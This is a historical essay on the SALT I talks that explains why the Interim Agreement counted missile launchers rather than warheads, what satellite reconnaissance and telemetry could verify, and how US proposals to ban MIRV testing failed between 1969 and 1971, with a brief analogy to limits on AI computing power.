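# Launcher counting in SALT I and the warhead buildup it permitted

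## Launchers, warheads and the balance of forces in 1969

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over their long-range nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ran from November 1969 to May 1972 and produced two agreements. The ABM Treaty restricted anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which try to destroy incoming warheads. The Interim Agreement froze the number of each side's launchers for long-range ballistic missiles over a five-year period. A launcher is the fixed equipment that fires such a missile, either an underground silo or a launch tube in a submarine.

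The Interim Agreement limited launchers, which satellites could count, but set no limit on the warheads that do the damage. The United States had already begun in 1970 to deploy missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets, and the Soviet Union followed in 1975. Both arsenals then grew within the agreed launcher totals. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would similarly limit computing power, which outsiders have some hope of measuring, because the capability of an AI system is much harder to measure.

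### From launcher to warhead

Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) work in much the same way. The rocket burns for a few minutes, gives its payload a precise speed and direction, and drops away. The payload then coasts through space and falls to its target. A shell called a reentry vehicle protects the warhead from the heat of the atmosphere on the way down. Each reentry vehicle holds one warhead, so counting either gives the same number.

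A launcher is a poor guide to what its missile carries. Crews can replace the missile in a silo, and the United States planned to replace the first two models of its main ICBM, the Minuteman, one for one with a third. Before 1970 this hardly mattered. Most missiles carried a single reentry vehicle, and none in service could attack more than one target, so the number of silos and submarine tubes was a fair count of the separate targets the missiles could strike.

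The exception on the American side was the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile that entered service in 1964 carrying three warheads in multiple reentry vehicles (MRV). Buchonnet (1976) explains in *MIRV*, a formerly secret history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, that the crew aims such a missile at the centre of one target and the reentry vehicles spread over the area in a simple pattern. Three explosions around a city do more damage than one in the middle, but the crew cannot aim the three warheads at different cities.

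Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) remove that restriction by using a small extra stage on top of the rocket, called the bus. The bus has its own guidance system and small rocket motors that can stop and restart. After the main rocket burns out, the bus steers onto a path that ends at the first target and releases one reentry vehicle. The reentry vehicle has no engine, so the position and velocity of the bus at release determine where it lands. The bus then fires its motors again, shifts onto a path to the second target, and releases the next vehicle, repeating this until it is empty. A small change in speed moves the point of impact a long way because it acts over the whole remaining flight.

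The bus carries little propellant, so its targets have to lie within one region, the missile's footprint, usually a few hundred kilometres across. Weight is also a constraint. A missile's throw-weight, the weight it can deliver, has to cover the bus and its fuel as well as the warheads, so each warhead must be smaller. The Minuteman III carried three warheads of about 170 kilotons each, where the Minuteman II had carried one of 1.2 megatons. An influential faction in the US Air Force disliked this trade-off and insisted on large warheads on a larger number of missiles, according to Buchonnet, who dates the MIRV concept to 1962 and early 1963. Much of the technology came from space programmes. In April 1960 a rocket stage named Able-Star released several satellites from a single platform, and a later stage, Transtage, could place satellites in different orbits one after another, as a bus does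 with warheads and their targets.

Buchonnet attributes the American MIRV programme to the growing list of targets and the need to get past Soviet defences. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study that draws on testimony to Congress, treats the list of targets as the main reason. The first American ICBM with MIRVs, the Minuteman III, entered service in 1970, and the first American SLBM with MIRVs, the Poseidon, followed in 1971.

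### Deterrence, counterforce and missile defence

American policy in these years rested on second-strike deterrence. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under President Johnson, defined it in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said the United States deterred a nuclear attack by keeping an assured-destruction capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike (McNamara, 1967). He defined a first-strike capability as the ability to eliminate the victim's retaliatory forces, not merely to shoot first. He judged that the Soviet Union had no such capability and could not acquire one in the foreseeable future.

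He thought the margin was wide. By his figures, the American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. Four hundred of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would have destroyed over a third of its population and half of its industry.

Retaliation can fail because the attacker destroys the victim's weapons before launch or because a missile defence shoots them down in flight. Planners use the term "counterforce" for aiming nuclear weapons at the other side's nuclear forces. While each missile carried one warhead, counterforce against silos was unfavourable to the attacker, who had to use at least one missile for every missile he destroyed. With MIRVs, a single missile could threaten several silos if its warheads were accurate enough.

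MIRVs also affect the second point of failure. If everything worked, a defence with 100 interceptors, each able to destroy one reentry vehicle, might stop an attack by 100 single-warhead missiles. If each missile carried three warheads, 300 reentry vehicles would arrive, and 200 would get through even if every interceptor hit its target. The defender would need 200 more interceptors to restore the balance, while the attacker would have built no new missiles. Real defences would fail sooner, because many objects arriving at nearly the same moment can overload radars before the interceptors run out.

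American officials understood this a decade before SALT. In early 1958 a Pentagon committee recommended that missile designers take anti-missile defences seriously, and it listed multiple warheads among the countermeasures. In May 1960 Jack Ruina, who was responsible for air defence in the Pentagon's research directorate, told Congress that Nike-Zeus, then the American ABM system, should not be deployed, partly because an enemy could saturate it at a tolerable cost. An attacker could also use decoys instead of real warheads. Buchonnet records that the Air Force tried for years to build good decoys for Minuteman but never reached the performance it wanted, and that by 1963 studies already favoured extra warheads over decoys unless the defence could intercept a very large number of objects.

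MIRVs also created pressure for ABMs, because a state that fears for its silos has a reason to put interceptors around them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), a secret study written jointly by several departments to prepare the American position for SALT, described how ABMs create a need for MIRVs to get through them, while MIRVs create a need for ABMs to protect the missiles. If the two governments could ban both, or hold ABMs to a low level, they might need neither.

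### The two forces in mid-1969

The same study compared the two arsenals as they would stand on 30 June 1969, the end of the American fiscal year. The Soviet figures were intelligence estimates, some given as ranges.

| End of fiscal 1969 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, hardened | 1,054 | 904–914 |
| ICBM launchers, soft | 0 | 142 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 204–220 |
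| Heavy bombers | 581 | 140–150 |
| Warheads on ICBMs | 1,065 | 1,182 |
| Warheads on SLBMs | 512 | 104 |
| Weapons on heavy bombers | 2,629 | 219 |
| All warheads | 4,206 | 1,505 |
| Total yield, megatons | 5,826 | 7,372 |

A hardened launcher is a silo built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, and a soft launcher has little or no such protection. The warhead rows do not match the launcher rows exactly because they include missiles on research and development launchers and leave out submarine missiles that were not on line at the time. The inclusion of research and development launchers presumably explains why there are more ICBM warheads than operational ICBM launchers. The officials also used a counting rule, which sets how many units a weapon counts as regardless of what it carries. They entered each Polaris A-3 as one warhead because its three reentry vehicles could not go to separate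 targets.

In 1969 the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union had 1,046 to 1,056, counting both hardened and soft launchers. The United States led by about three to one in submarine launch tubes. But the Soviet Union was building fast, and the table omits an estimated 228 to 290 ICBM launchers and 208 to 256 SLBM launchers that were still under construction. Including these brings the Soviet total to between 1,686 and 1,822 missile launchers, against 1,710 for the United States, so the American lead in launchers was about to disappear.

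The United States had almost three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, mostly because of its bombers. MIRVs played no part, since neither side had deployed any. If each Polaris A-3 is counted as one warhead, the United States had 1,577 missile warheads and the Soviet Union had 1,286. But the United States had about four times as many heavy bombers, and each carried four or five weapons on average, compared with one or two on a Soviet bomber. Bombers were the first case in which a count of delivery vehicles hid a large difference in weapons, and the Interim Agreement would leave them out altogether.

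Total yield reversed the order again, with the Soviet Union ahead by about a quarter because its ICBM warheads averaged some five megatons against 1.6 for the American ones. Yield overstates this lead. The area an explosion destroys grows more slowly than its yield, so several small warheads do more damage to cities than one large warhead with the same total. Analysts correct for this by converting arsenals into one-megaton equivalents, and on that scale the United States led by 4,528 to 2,835. The size of the Soviet warheads still mattered later, because missiles able to lift such loads had room for many smaller warheads once Soviet engineers learned to build a bus.

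The comparison also depended on which weapons counted as strategic. It excluded 673 Soviet launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, most of which threatened Western Europe, and several hundred Soviet medium bombers. It also excluded American tactical aircraft in Europe and on carriers, some of which could reach Soviet territory. The authors believed that including these systems would have improved the Soviet position considerably without removing the American lead in warheads.

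The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and its partners judged that force loadings, meaning the warheads and their yield, were a better basis for comparison than the size of the force. So the American government knew, six months before the talks opened, that launchers were the poorer measure of what the two arsenals could do.

The differences mattered less for deterrence than the table suggests. The study estimated that the American forces surviving a Soviet first strike could still kill 43 percent of the Soviet population by blast alone. ICBMs alone could kill 39 percent, bombers 30 percent and submarine missiles 29 percent, so the loss of any two of the three would still leave a strong deterrent. The study projected that a full nuclear war in mid-1970 would kill between 100 and 120 million people on each side, whoever struck first, so neither government had much reason to rush to attack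 in a crisis. It described this situation as fairly stable but expressed concern about future developments, above all the combination of MIRVs and ABMs.

### How the talks came about

As early as January 1964, at a disarmament conference in Geneva, the United States had proposed freezing the number and characteristics of offensive and defensive strategic nuclear vehicles, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recounts in *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The proposal did not lead to an agreement. By 1966 the Soviet Union had begun to deploy an ABM system around Moscow, and the United States was developing its own.

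On 27 January 1967 President Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and proposed talks on limiting both offensive and defensive missile launchers. Kosygin agreed in principle a month later, and Johnson announced this to the press on 2 March. Over the following months American diplomats outlined to Moscow a plan to level off missile forces and leave reductions for later. The limit would apply to launchers rather than missiles because that made verification simpler. The United States was ready to rely as far as possible on national means of verification, such as satellites, which a state operates without entering the other's territory. The outline no longer included the 1964 idea of freezing weapons' characteristics as well as their numbers.

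The Soviet government then did not pursue the matter. At Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Johnson complained to Kosygin that nothing had happened in the three months since Kosygin had said he was ready for discussions. *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, a paper by Read, the State Department's executive secretary, summarises their exchange. In September the United States announced a limited ABM system, which it justified mainly by a possible Chinese threat. Moscow's reasons for delaying are uncertain. State Department historians say that Soviet leaders tied the talks to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency admitted in 1969 that it had no complete explanation, but thought that the Soviet military had resisted.

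A Soviet speech at the United Nations in April 1968 gave the first public sign of a change, and on 1 July the two governments announced that they would negotiate. Moscow offered to begin talks in Geneva on 30 September. Shortly after making this offer, on 20 August, Soviet forces led the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Washington never formally replied.

The Soviet Foreign Ministry renewed its offer of talks on 20 January 1969, the day Richard Nixon became president. Nixon supported talks but first ordered a long review, which included the NSSM-28 study. In October the two governments set a date and place, and the delegations met in Helsinki on 17 November. Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American side. The exploratory first session lasted five weeks, and the main negotiations opened in Vienna the following April, according to FAS.

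The delay was harmful because the United States continued testing its MIRVs in the meantime. Flight tests had begun on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion. If talks had opened in Geneva that September, the tests would have been under way for six weeks. By the time the delegations met in Helsinki, they had been under way for fifteen months.

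## What satellites could count, and why launchers became the unit

Before the talks could open, officials in Washington had to decide what to limit and how to check that Moscow complied. Clarence Smith writes in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that checking was hard because the Soviet Union was a "denied area", a police state that restricted movement and foreign contacts, and its air defences kept out reconnaissance aircraft. Spies had too little access to weapons and remote test sites. The American agencies therefore developed satellite cameras and signal-interception systems that could work from outside Soviet territory. Arms negotiators came to call such systems national technical means.

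### Counting silos and submarines

Around 1970 the United States photographed the Soviet Union with two kinds of satellite. Corona, which first returned film in August 1960, covered large areas on each pass, and its best camera could show objects about two metres across. Gambit covered much smaller areas but could show objects of about 60 centimetres or less. Both dropped their film in capsules that aircraft caught on the way down, so analysts saw the photographs days or weeks after they were taken. A third system, Hexagon, first flew in June 1971 and combined wide coverage with detail approaching Gambit's.

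A resolution of two metres is enough to find a silo, because building one takes many months and disturbs a lot of ground. Crews lay roads, dig a deep shaft, pour concrete, fit a heavy door and fence the site. Analysts compared photographs of the same place from successive missions and followed the work from the first excavation to the finished cover, without needing to see the missile. Cloud could spoil several missions in a row without hiding all of the construction.

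Intelligence estimates from the early 1960s illustrate the results. One *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, reported 18 ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers at various stages of construction. Analysts judged that 105 to 120 of these were operational on 1 October 1963, and they could tell that work on all 18 complexes had begun before December 1961. Another estimate published by the State Department gives about 675 launch positions for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. Analysts saw construction slowing or stopping and concluded that the deployment was nearly complete. By 1969 the total had hardly changed.

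By then the count of finished ICBM launchers was precise. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's high estimate was only one percent above its low estimate. For launchers still under construction, the high estimate was more than a quarter above the low one, presumably because a newly cleared site does not show how many silos it will hold.

Submarines were even easier to count. They spent months in the building yards, and every submarine of the new Soviet class carried 16 launch tubes, so analysts counted the hulls and multiplied by 16. Only the number of hulls was uncertain. The agency counted six or seven finished submarines, with 96 to 112 tubes, and 13 to 16 more under construction, with 208 to 256.

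### Flight tests and the closed nose cone

A photograph of a silo gives little information about the missile inside, so analysts depended on flight tests. Soviet engineers launched ICBMs from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan towards the Kamchatka peninsula, and sometimes on into the Pacific. During flight, the missile radioed measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the engineers on the ground. American listening posts, some in northern Iran, picked up the same signals. Radars, including one on the Aleutian island of Shemya, tracked the objects that came down at the end of the flight.

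Telemetry let analysts estimate the mass of a payload from thousands of kilometres away. Acceleration equals force divided by mass, so an analyst who knows a rocket's thrust can use its acceleration to calculate the mass it is pushing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected analysts with telemetry from powered flight to notice a change of more than about 10 percent in what a missile could carry after one or two firings. Radar could show a change of about 25 percent in the actual payload, but confirming it might take several firings.

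Accuracy was harder to judge. It depends partly on guidance and partly on the shape of the reentry vehicle, since a slender one passes through the atmosphere faster and the wind disturbs it less. The agency thought it could probably detect an effort to achieve high accuracy, but not necessarily learn how accurate the missiles had become. Radio signals also helped guide Soviet missiles during the boost phase, so Soviet engineers might improve their accuracy with no apparent change to the system. The State Department's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967) had already listed missile accuracy, silo hardness and operational reliability as matters on which estimates varied widely.

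MIRV tests are distinctive because radar can follow the reentry vehicles onto their separate paths. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was highly confident that it would identify a Soviet MIRV programme for ICBMs at least a year before the weapon entered service, provided that Soviet engineers tested it to full range. For submarine missiles, it put the chance at about even. Some officials took a more conservative view than the intelligence estimate and thought the Soviet Union could develop MIRVs without any tests that the United States could detect and identify, though at greater cost and risk.

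Analysts could disagree even about a test they had all observed. Between August 1968 and May 1969, the Soviet Union successfully flew its largest ICBM, the SS-9, seven times with three reentry vehicles on board. Most American analysts saw no sign that the three could go to separate targets, but a minority suspected a crude MIRV.

Once testing ended, there was no further evidence of how many warheads a missile carried. A deployed missile stood under a closed silo door with its warheads inside a nose cone, and the silo looked the same from above whether the missile carried one warhead or three. The US Air Force, for example, planned to put more than 500 Minuteman IIIs into existing silos, which needed only internal changes. The agency concluded about the Soviet side: "We could not detect the deployment of MIRVs once they are developed."

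The size of a silo did not show how much its missile could carry either. The agency estimated that with advanced launch techniques both countries could raise the throw-weight of their missiles by a factor of two to three without enlarging their silos. American officials on both sides of the debate over banning MIRVs expected that, once deployment began, each government would have to assume the other had fitted multiple warheads to as many missiles as it could.

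### The choice of the launcher

Negotiators could have limited warheads, missiles or launchers. Warheads mattered most, but no one could count them from outside. Missiles were almost as hard to count, because they could leave the factory in closed railway wagons and sit for years in sheds, where satellites could not see them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that missiles "cannot be counted accurately". It did not consider limits on production, except for mobile systems, because checking them would require intrusive inspection. The count therefore excluded spare missiles in storage.

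The agency also accepted this because it believed that a country's strategic capability depends more on its launchers than on its missiles. A spare ICBM is of little use without a silo to fire it from, and reloading a silo during a nuclear war would have been slow at best. This is a good reason not to count missiles without launchers, but it doesn't apply to the missiles already in silos, which were about to carry more warheads.

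The argument about spares did not always hold for defensive missiles. American intelligence estimated that crews could reload the launchers of Galosh, the ABM system around Moscow, and fire more than one interceptor from each. Some officials suggested counting each such launcher as two or more, but the agency had found no precise way to verify how many times crews could reload a launcher.

The preference for launchers went back to an outline that American diplomats had given Moscow before Nixon took office, which promised "maximum reliance" on national means. On 7 July 1968, a committee of senior officials began work on a detailed position. On 18 July, the intelligence agencies issued Special National Intelligence Estimate 11-13-68, which assessed how well they could monitor certain limits on Soviet strategic weapons. In August, the committee agreed on a basic proposal, which the Arms Control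 and Disarmament Agency later described as very similar to the third of the four packages it studied in 1969.

That package would have frozen the number of land-based and submarine launchers and banned mobile land-based missiles. Neither side could have enlarged its silos, moved them or changed their basic external appearance, but both could have tested and deployed MIRVs. Nearly everything the package prohibited would have been visible in photographs, and the agency thought it could verify the whole package with high confidence. So the plan to freeze launchers without limiting warheads existed in outline four years before the Interim Agreement.

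By 1969 the departments disagreed about mobile missiles, MIRVs and ABM radars, but not about silos. The agency listed the open issues under each weapon, and for the number of fixed ICBM launchers it wrote "None". The agency, which could also draw on a 1969 successor to the special estimate, judged the possible limits as follows.

| Limit | What national means alone could verify, May 1969 |
|---|---|
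| Fixed ICBM launchers | The number, with high confidence and within close tolerances |
| Missile submarines and their launchers | The number, with high confidence |
| Fixed ABM launchers | The number, with high confidence if the agreement also limited ABM radars |
| Bombers | Probably the number, with high confidence, once both sides agreed which types to include |
| Ban on mobile ICBMs | A violation, by the time some 100 to 300 were in the field |
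| Ceiling on mobile ICBMs | The general size of the force, not an exact number |
| Ban on developing MIRVs for ICBMs | A violation, at least a year before service, if engineers tested to full range |
| Ban on developing MIRVs for SLBMs | A violation, with about an even chance |
| Ban on deploying MIRVs after testing | Nothing |
| Ban on putting ICBMs in silos built for shorter-range missiles | Nothing with any confidence; this affected 135 launchers |

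Mobile missiles were hard to count because they need no excavation. A total ban was easier to check than a ceiling, since a single sighting would prove a violation, while checking a ceiling would require a complete count. The agency thought inspectors would not have helped much.

Replacing old silos with new ones was also hard to verify. An analyst could easily find the new silo in satellite images, but could not be sure the old one was out of use unless crews had destroyed it and left a crater. It was also very hard to tell from above whether the new shaft was deep enough for a larger missile.

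The agency believed it would almost certainly detect a major change in Soviet strength, but it admitted that the Soviet Union could make minor increases without being caught. The launcher count could be off by a good deal before the error threatened deterrence. In one case, the analysts assumed that MIRVs were banned and that each side had 200 ABM launchers. American retaliation would then kill an estimated 33 percent of the Soviet population. If the Soviet Union added 700 accurate ICBMs before the United States could respond, the figure fell to 29 percent. At the Soviet rate of about 200 silos a year, building 700 would have taken three and a half years.

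### Doubts in the National Security Council

The president and his advisers discussed these judgements in June 1969. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record unease. George Lincoln, director of the Office of Emergency Preparedness, asked whether the verification capability could be neutralised. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied, "Sure, very easily." The notes are terse and give no method, but he may have had in mind camouflage, coded telemetry or an attack on the satellites.

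Later in the same meeting Helms said that cloud continuously covered more than half of the areas his analysts had to search. He said monitoring an agreement would not be easy, but that the agencies could probably give timely warning of any cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance. This can be consistent with his first answer, though it seems to contradict it. The Soviet Union could perhaps blind the satellites, but Washington would then know that something was wrong, even if it could no longer count silos.

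The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had assumed that Moscow would not interfere directly, because the United States could respond against Soviet intelligence operations and interference would cause general political trouble. The 1972 agreements made non-interference a legal obligation.

The notes also show how much confidence in a flight-test ban, later a subject of dispute, depended on where analysts looked. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said the United States could not deploy a weapon in secret but the Soviet Union could. Gerard Smith asked whether the United States wouldn't see the Soviet test firings. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that the Soviet Union could test its weapon on a shorter-range missile.

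Nixon complained to Helms that the intelligence community's estimates had been 50 percent too low from 1965 to 1968, and he wanted facts kept apart from opinions. Estimates had also been too high. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate later published by the State Department, describes a "sharp downward revision" in the estimated number of Soviet ICBMs after new information arrived.

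Neither failure is strong evidence against a launcher limit. The 1961 correction came as satellite photography was beginning to replace guesswork. Nixon was probably thinking of forecasts, which had underestimated how many silos the Soviet Union would build. Checking a treaty requires counting existing silos, which is easier than forecasting. Still, according to Clarence Smith, by October 1964 analysts were disputing both the capabilities of Soviet ICBMs and the number of deployed sites, because they had more data to disagree about.

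### The refusal of inspectors

Counting warheads on deployed missiles would have required inspectors to look under the nose cones, and Moscow had long refused to let foreigners near its weapons. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each country open its skies to the other's reconnaissance aircraft, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. In negotiations on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two governments limited the 1963 treaty to what they could verify from a distance. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because instruments outside the country could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes.

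Soviet leaders had practical reasons for secrecy as well as a general suspicion of espionage. In the early 1960s, secrecy hid how few ICBMs they had, and inspectors would have given American planners accurate locations for the bases. By 1969 satellites had removed much of this protection, at least for silos. But satellites had not revealed the guidance systems or the warheads, and an inspector close enough to count warheads might have learned about both. Inspection also conflicted with secrecy inside the country, where the state closed entire cities to its own citizens.

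The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought there was a "very high probability" that Moscow would reject any inspection on its territory. Washington had weakened its case by announcing in advance that it would rely on national means of verification as far as possible. According to the State Department notes of the June meeting, Nixon still wanted his negotiators to raise inspection, and to get something in return if they dropped it. Secretary of State William Rogers did not want to make it a major issue, because he feared that Moscow would question American good faith. Gerard Smith favoured asking for traditional inspections and supplementary measures, though he thought some agreements would need neither.

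The agency advised against a long campaign for inspectors because it would drag out the talks when a quick agreement was in the American interest. It proposed that negotiators sound out their Soviet counterparts on a few selective visits and, if the answer was no, go ahead with national means alone. The agency accepted that the resulting agreement might be less comprehensive than it wanted. It also warned that if an agreement left some systems unrestricted, both sides could hedge within its terms and the arms race "could continue in new channels".

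## The failed proposals to ban multiple warheads, 1969 to 1971

In May 1972 American officials had to explain why the new agreements did not limit MIRVs, and *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an official brief, blamed Moscow. According to the brief, Washington had wanted to limit testing and deployment, "essentially the most verifiable activities", while Moscow had wanted to limit production and deployment but had refused the inspectors who could have checked these "essentially unverifiable activities". The brief was inconsistent about deployment, which it described as both among the most verifiable activities and essentially unverifiable.

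The United States could not verify a deployment ban by itself, because a closed silo door hides the warheads. Nobody in Washington had seriously disputed this, and Jack Smith, a CIA official, told colleagues in July 1969 that everyone agreed on it. American instruments could, however, follow flight tests.

A ban on flight tests would have limited MIRVs indirectly. Engineers cannot reproduce the bus's whole sequence of manoeuvres on the ground, and commanders are unlikely to stake a deterrent on a weapon that has never flown. If neither side could test MIRVs, neither could deploy them with confidence, and it would matter much less that satellites couldn't see them. But the timing of a ban mattered as much as its terms, because once one side had finished its tests, it could fit MIRVs into its silos unseen, and the ban would mainly restrain the other.

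### The first tests and the call to stop them

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) traces the dispute to the Johnson administration. Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965. Two years later, State Department officials proposed a ban on testing any new kind of weapon, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that they would need on-site inspection to verify it. In 1968 Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a MIRV ban, but they left it out of the American position to avoid a fight with the military. The first MIRV test took place on 16 August, while the administration was completing that position.

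The delegation's instructions left a small opening, since they required it to refer any Soviet proposal to halt MIRV tests back to Washington. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the preparations, later argued that Johnson and Rusk would have proposed a complete ban on MIRVs and ABMs if the invasion of Czechoslovakia had not stopped the talks. He knew both the men and the papers, but this is one participant's interpretation of their intentions, and neither man put such a ban into the agreed position.

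By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. A halt that spring would have stopped the Minuteman programme after a quarter of these 28 tests.

In April 1969 Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, urged Nixon to propose to the Soviet Union an immediate moratorium on MIRV testing. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, advised against it, arguing that it would limit the president's options. Brooke had a good deal of support in Congress. In June, 45 members warned of the consequences of completing MIRV testing and beginning large-scale ABM deployment. The Senate later voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke that called for a halt to both sides' new strategic weapons.

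### "Stop Where We Are"

Gerard Smith wanted to go further than Brooke. In May 1969 he proposed that both countries halt their strategic programmes, a plan he called "Stop Where We Are". Like the 1968 package, it would have frozen the number of launchers, but it would also have banned MIRVs, mobile ICBMs and further ABM deployment. Smith argued that both sides already had enough missiles to retaliate after a first strike. If the Soviet Union built no more ABMs, the main reason for American MIRVs would disappear.

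Officials from the departments examined the plan in June, and the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record their arguments. Smith's agency had calculated that 79 percent of American ICBMs would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 with the freeze in place, and Smith thought 44 percent would survive without any agreement. One official replied that Safeguard, Nixon's planned ABM system for defending missile silos, could keep the second figure higher.

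Jack Smith reported that the intelligence agencies considered this broad freeze the easiest of the proposals to verify, although the Joint Chiefs dissented in part. Under a treaty that permits some new missiles, analysts have to decide whether each new thing they see is permitted, whereas under a complete freeze any new test or construction is grounds for suspicion. Kissinger objected that banning more kinds of weapon also gives analysts more to check, but he accepted that a halt to testing would make verification easier.

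Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff raised a better objection. If Soviet engineers found a fault in the SS-9, they might use tests of the repair to improve the missile's accuracy as well. American analysts would see the test flights but might not be able to tell what they were for, and the United States could not respond with its own programme without breaking the agreement. Spurgeon Keeny, one of Gerard Smith's deputies, conceded that an agreement could slowly erode this way. But the agency's calculations suggested that the United States would have time to notice, because its retaliation could still kill more than 40 percent of the Soviet population even if the Soviet Union secretly added 300 ICBMs, and 35 percent if it added 500 ABM launchers for wide-area defence.

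Major General Royal Allison, representing the Joint Chiefs, said that a ban on MIRVs or on testing them meant controlling technology, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. Better satellites or radars would not have met this objection. Gerard Smith replied that arms control made no sense on that principle, and he cited the 1963 test ban as an agreement that already controlled technology. He asked whether the government was willing to control as much of the arms race as it could verify. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, also of Kissinger's staff, doubted that it should be, because the United States might do better to keep some weapons even if it could completely verify a ban on them.

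Nixon had already called the plan "a gimmick" at that month's National Security Council meeting and compared it to a ceasefire in Vietnam. According to the State Department notes, he then asked General Wheeler whether it would bother him to stop testing for a year. Wheeler said it would, because the Americans could not yet be satisfied with their MIRVs, while the Soviet weapon might be ready, and a halt would leave the United States with single warheads. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird thought the two sides might end up about even. When Nixon asked why MIRVs were important, Wheeler cited the number of targets they could hit and added that the Minuteman III would be accurate.

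Smith asked the meeting to look ten years ahead. Soviet missiles could lift more than American ones, so they would eventually carry more warheads, and he expected both countries to be worse off. In June his agency estimated that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight MIRVs to each SS-9, so that 400 of these missiles would carry 3,200 accurate warheads. That is about three warheads for every American ICBM silo, against a Safeguard system with a few hundred interceptors. Kieninger reports that Lynn and Sonnenfeldt came to support Smith's plan, as did Laird until September, when he changed his mind because he doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet missile defences.

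On 17 July Kissinger asked why anyone should prefer a broad agreement to a narrow one. Smith answered that when negotiators leave some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and "might fool yourself that you have accomplished something". He added that a narrow agreement would recognise the Soviet Union as an equal and get too little in return. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for that day show that Kissinger repeated the argument correctly in his summary and asked whether a ban on MIRV testing, as opposed to deployment, needed inspectors at all. Allison said inspectors would be necessary for anything that raised doubts, but did not explain what they would see in a flight test that radar would miss.

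Four days later Nixon told Smith to explore Soviet intentions at the opening session without setting out the full range of American ideas. On 3 November Smith tried again, writing to Kissinger that a suspension of MIRV tests was the only thing Moscow might consider a fair return for halting its missile construction. Nixon had told Kissinger in October that MIRVs were the one issue on which he really wanted to "hold the line", and he gave the delegation no authority to raise them. The Soviet delegates in Helsinki did not raise them either. Smith thought they might have been counting on Congress and the public to force the Americans to raise the issue first.

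### The offers of April 1970

Ronald Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum of 13 March, wrote that the United States had tested enough to stop and still deploy MIRVs that could get through Soviet defences. A test ban, which Wheeler had feared nine months earlier would favour Moscow, would now preserve an American lead. Spiers saw that the Soviet Union might refuse a ban for that reason, but he called this a problem of negotiation, not of verification.

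Spiers favoured a MIRV ban combined with very low ABM levels. He agreed that a ban on deployment alone would need random inspections, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. He therefore proposed adding a ban on flight tests, wide enough to prevent evasion. It would cover every kind of multiple reentry vehicle, including MRVs, because tests of one kind can advance another. It would also cover manoeuvring reentry vehicles, as well as decoys and other penetration aids that work inside the atmosphere. He also thought it desirable that both sides announce their missile tests in advance and fly them only on agreed ranges. His department thought Soviet tests of multiple warheads had not yet gone far enough to make such a ban impractical, but the Pentagon disagreed.

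Spiers also projected what would happen if the talks failed to limit MIRVs and ABMs. The SS-9 could lift about seven times as much as a Minuteman. By 1975 the Soviet Union could have up to 3,600 reentry vehicles, including 1,700 able to destroy hardened targets. By the end of the decade it could have up to 4,600, including 3,300 able to destroy such targets. The United States planned to have more than 7,000 reentry vehicles by 1976. Spiers expected the American lead to grow in the early 1970s and the Soviet advantage in payload to matter in the later years, with each side adding weapons as a hedge against the other.

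Even so, he did not recommend proposing the ban immediately. He recommended that the delegation first seek launcher limits, to stop the construction of SS-9s, and the lowest ABM level it could get, while keeping a MIRV ban open. The State Department's supporters of a ban therefore also gave priority to limiting launchers.

On 27 March 1970, Kissinger passed on Nixon's order for four detailed negotiating options, only one of which banned MIRVs (Kissinger, 1970, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*). In April the US delegation went to Vienna with an offer to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, on condition that each side admit inspectors. The Soviet delegation responded with a proposal to ban production and deployment, but not testing, without inspectors. The General Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers to the US government, later suggested combining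 the two proposals.

| Proposal | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 1970 | Ban | No limit | Ban | Required |
| Soviet Union, April 1970 | No limit | Ban | Ban | None |
| General Advisory Committee, December 1970 | Ban | Ban | Ban | Not required |

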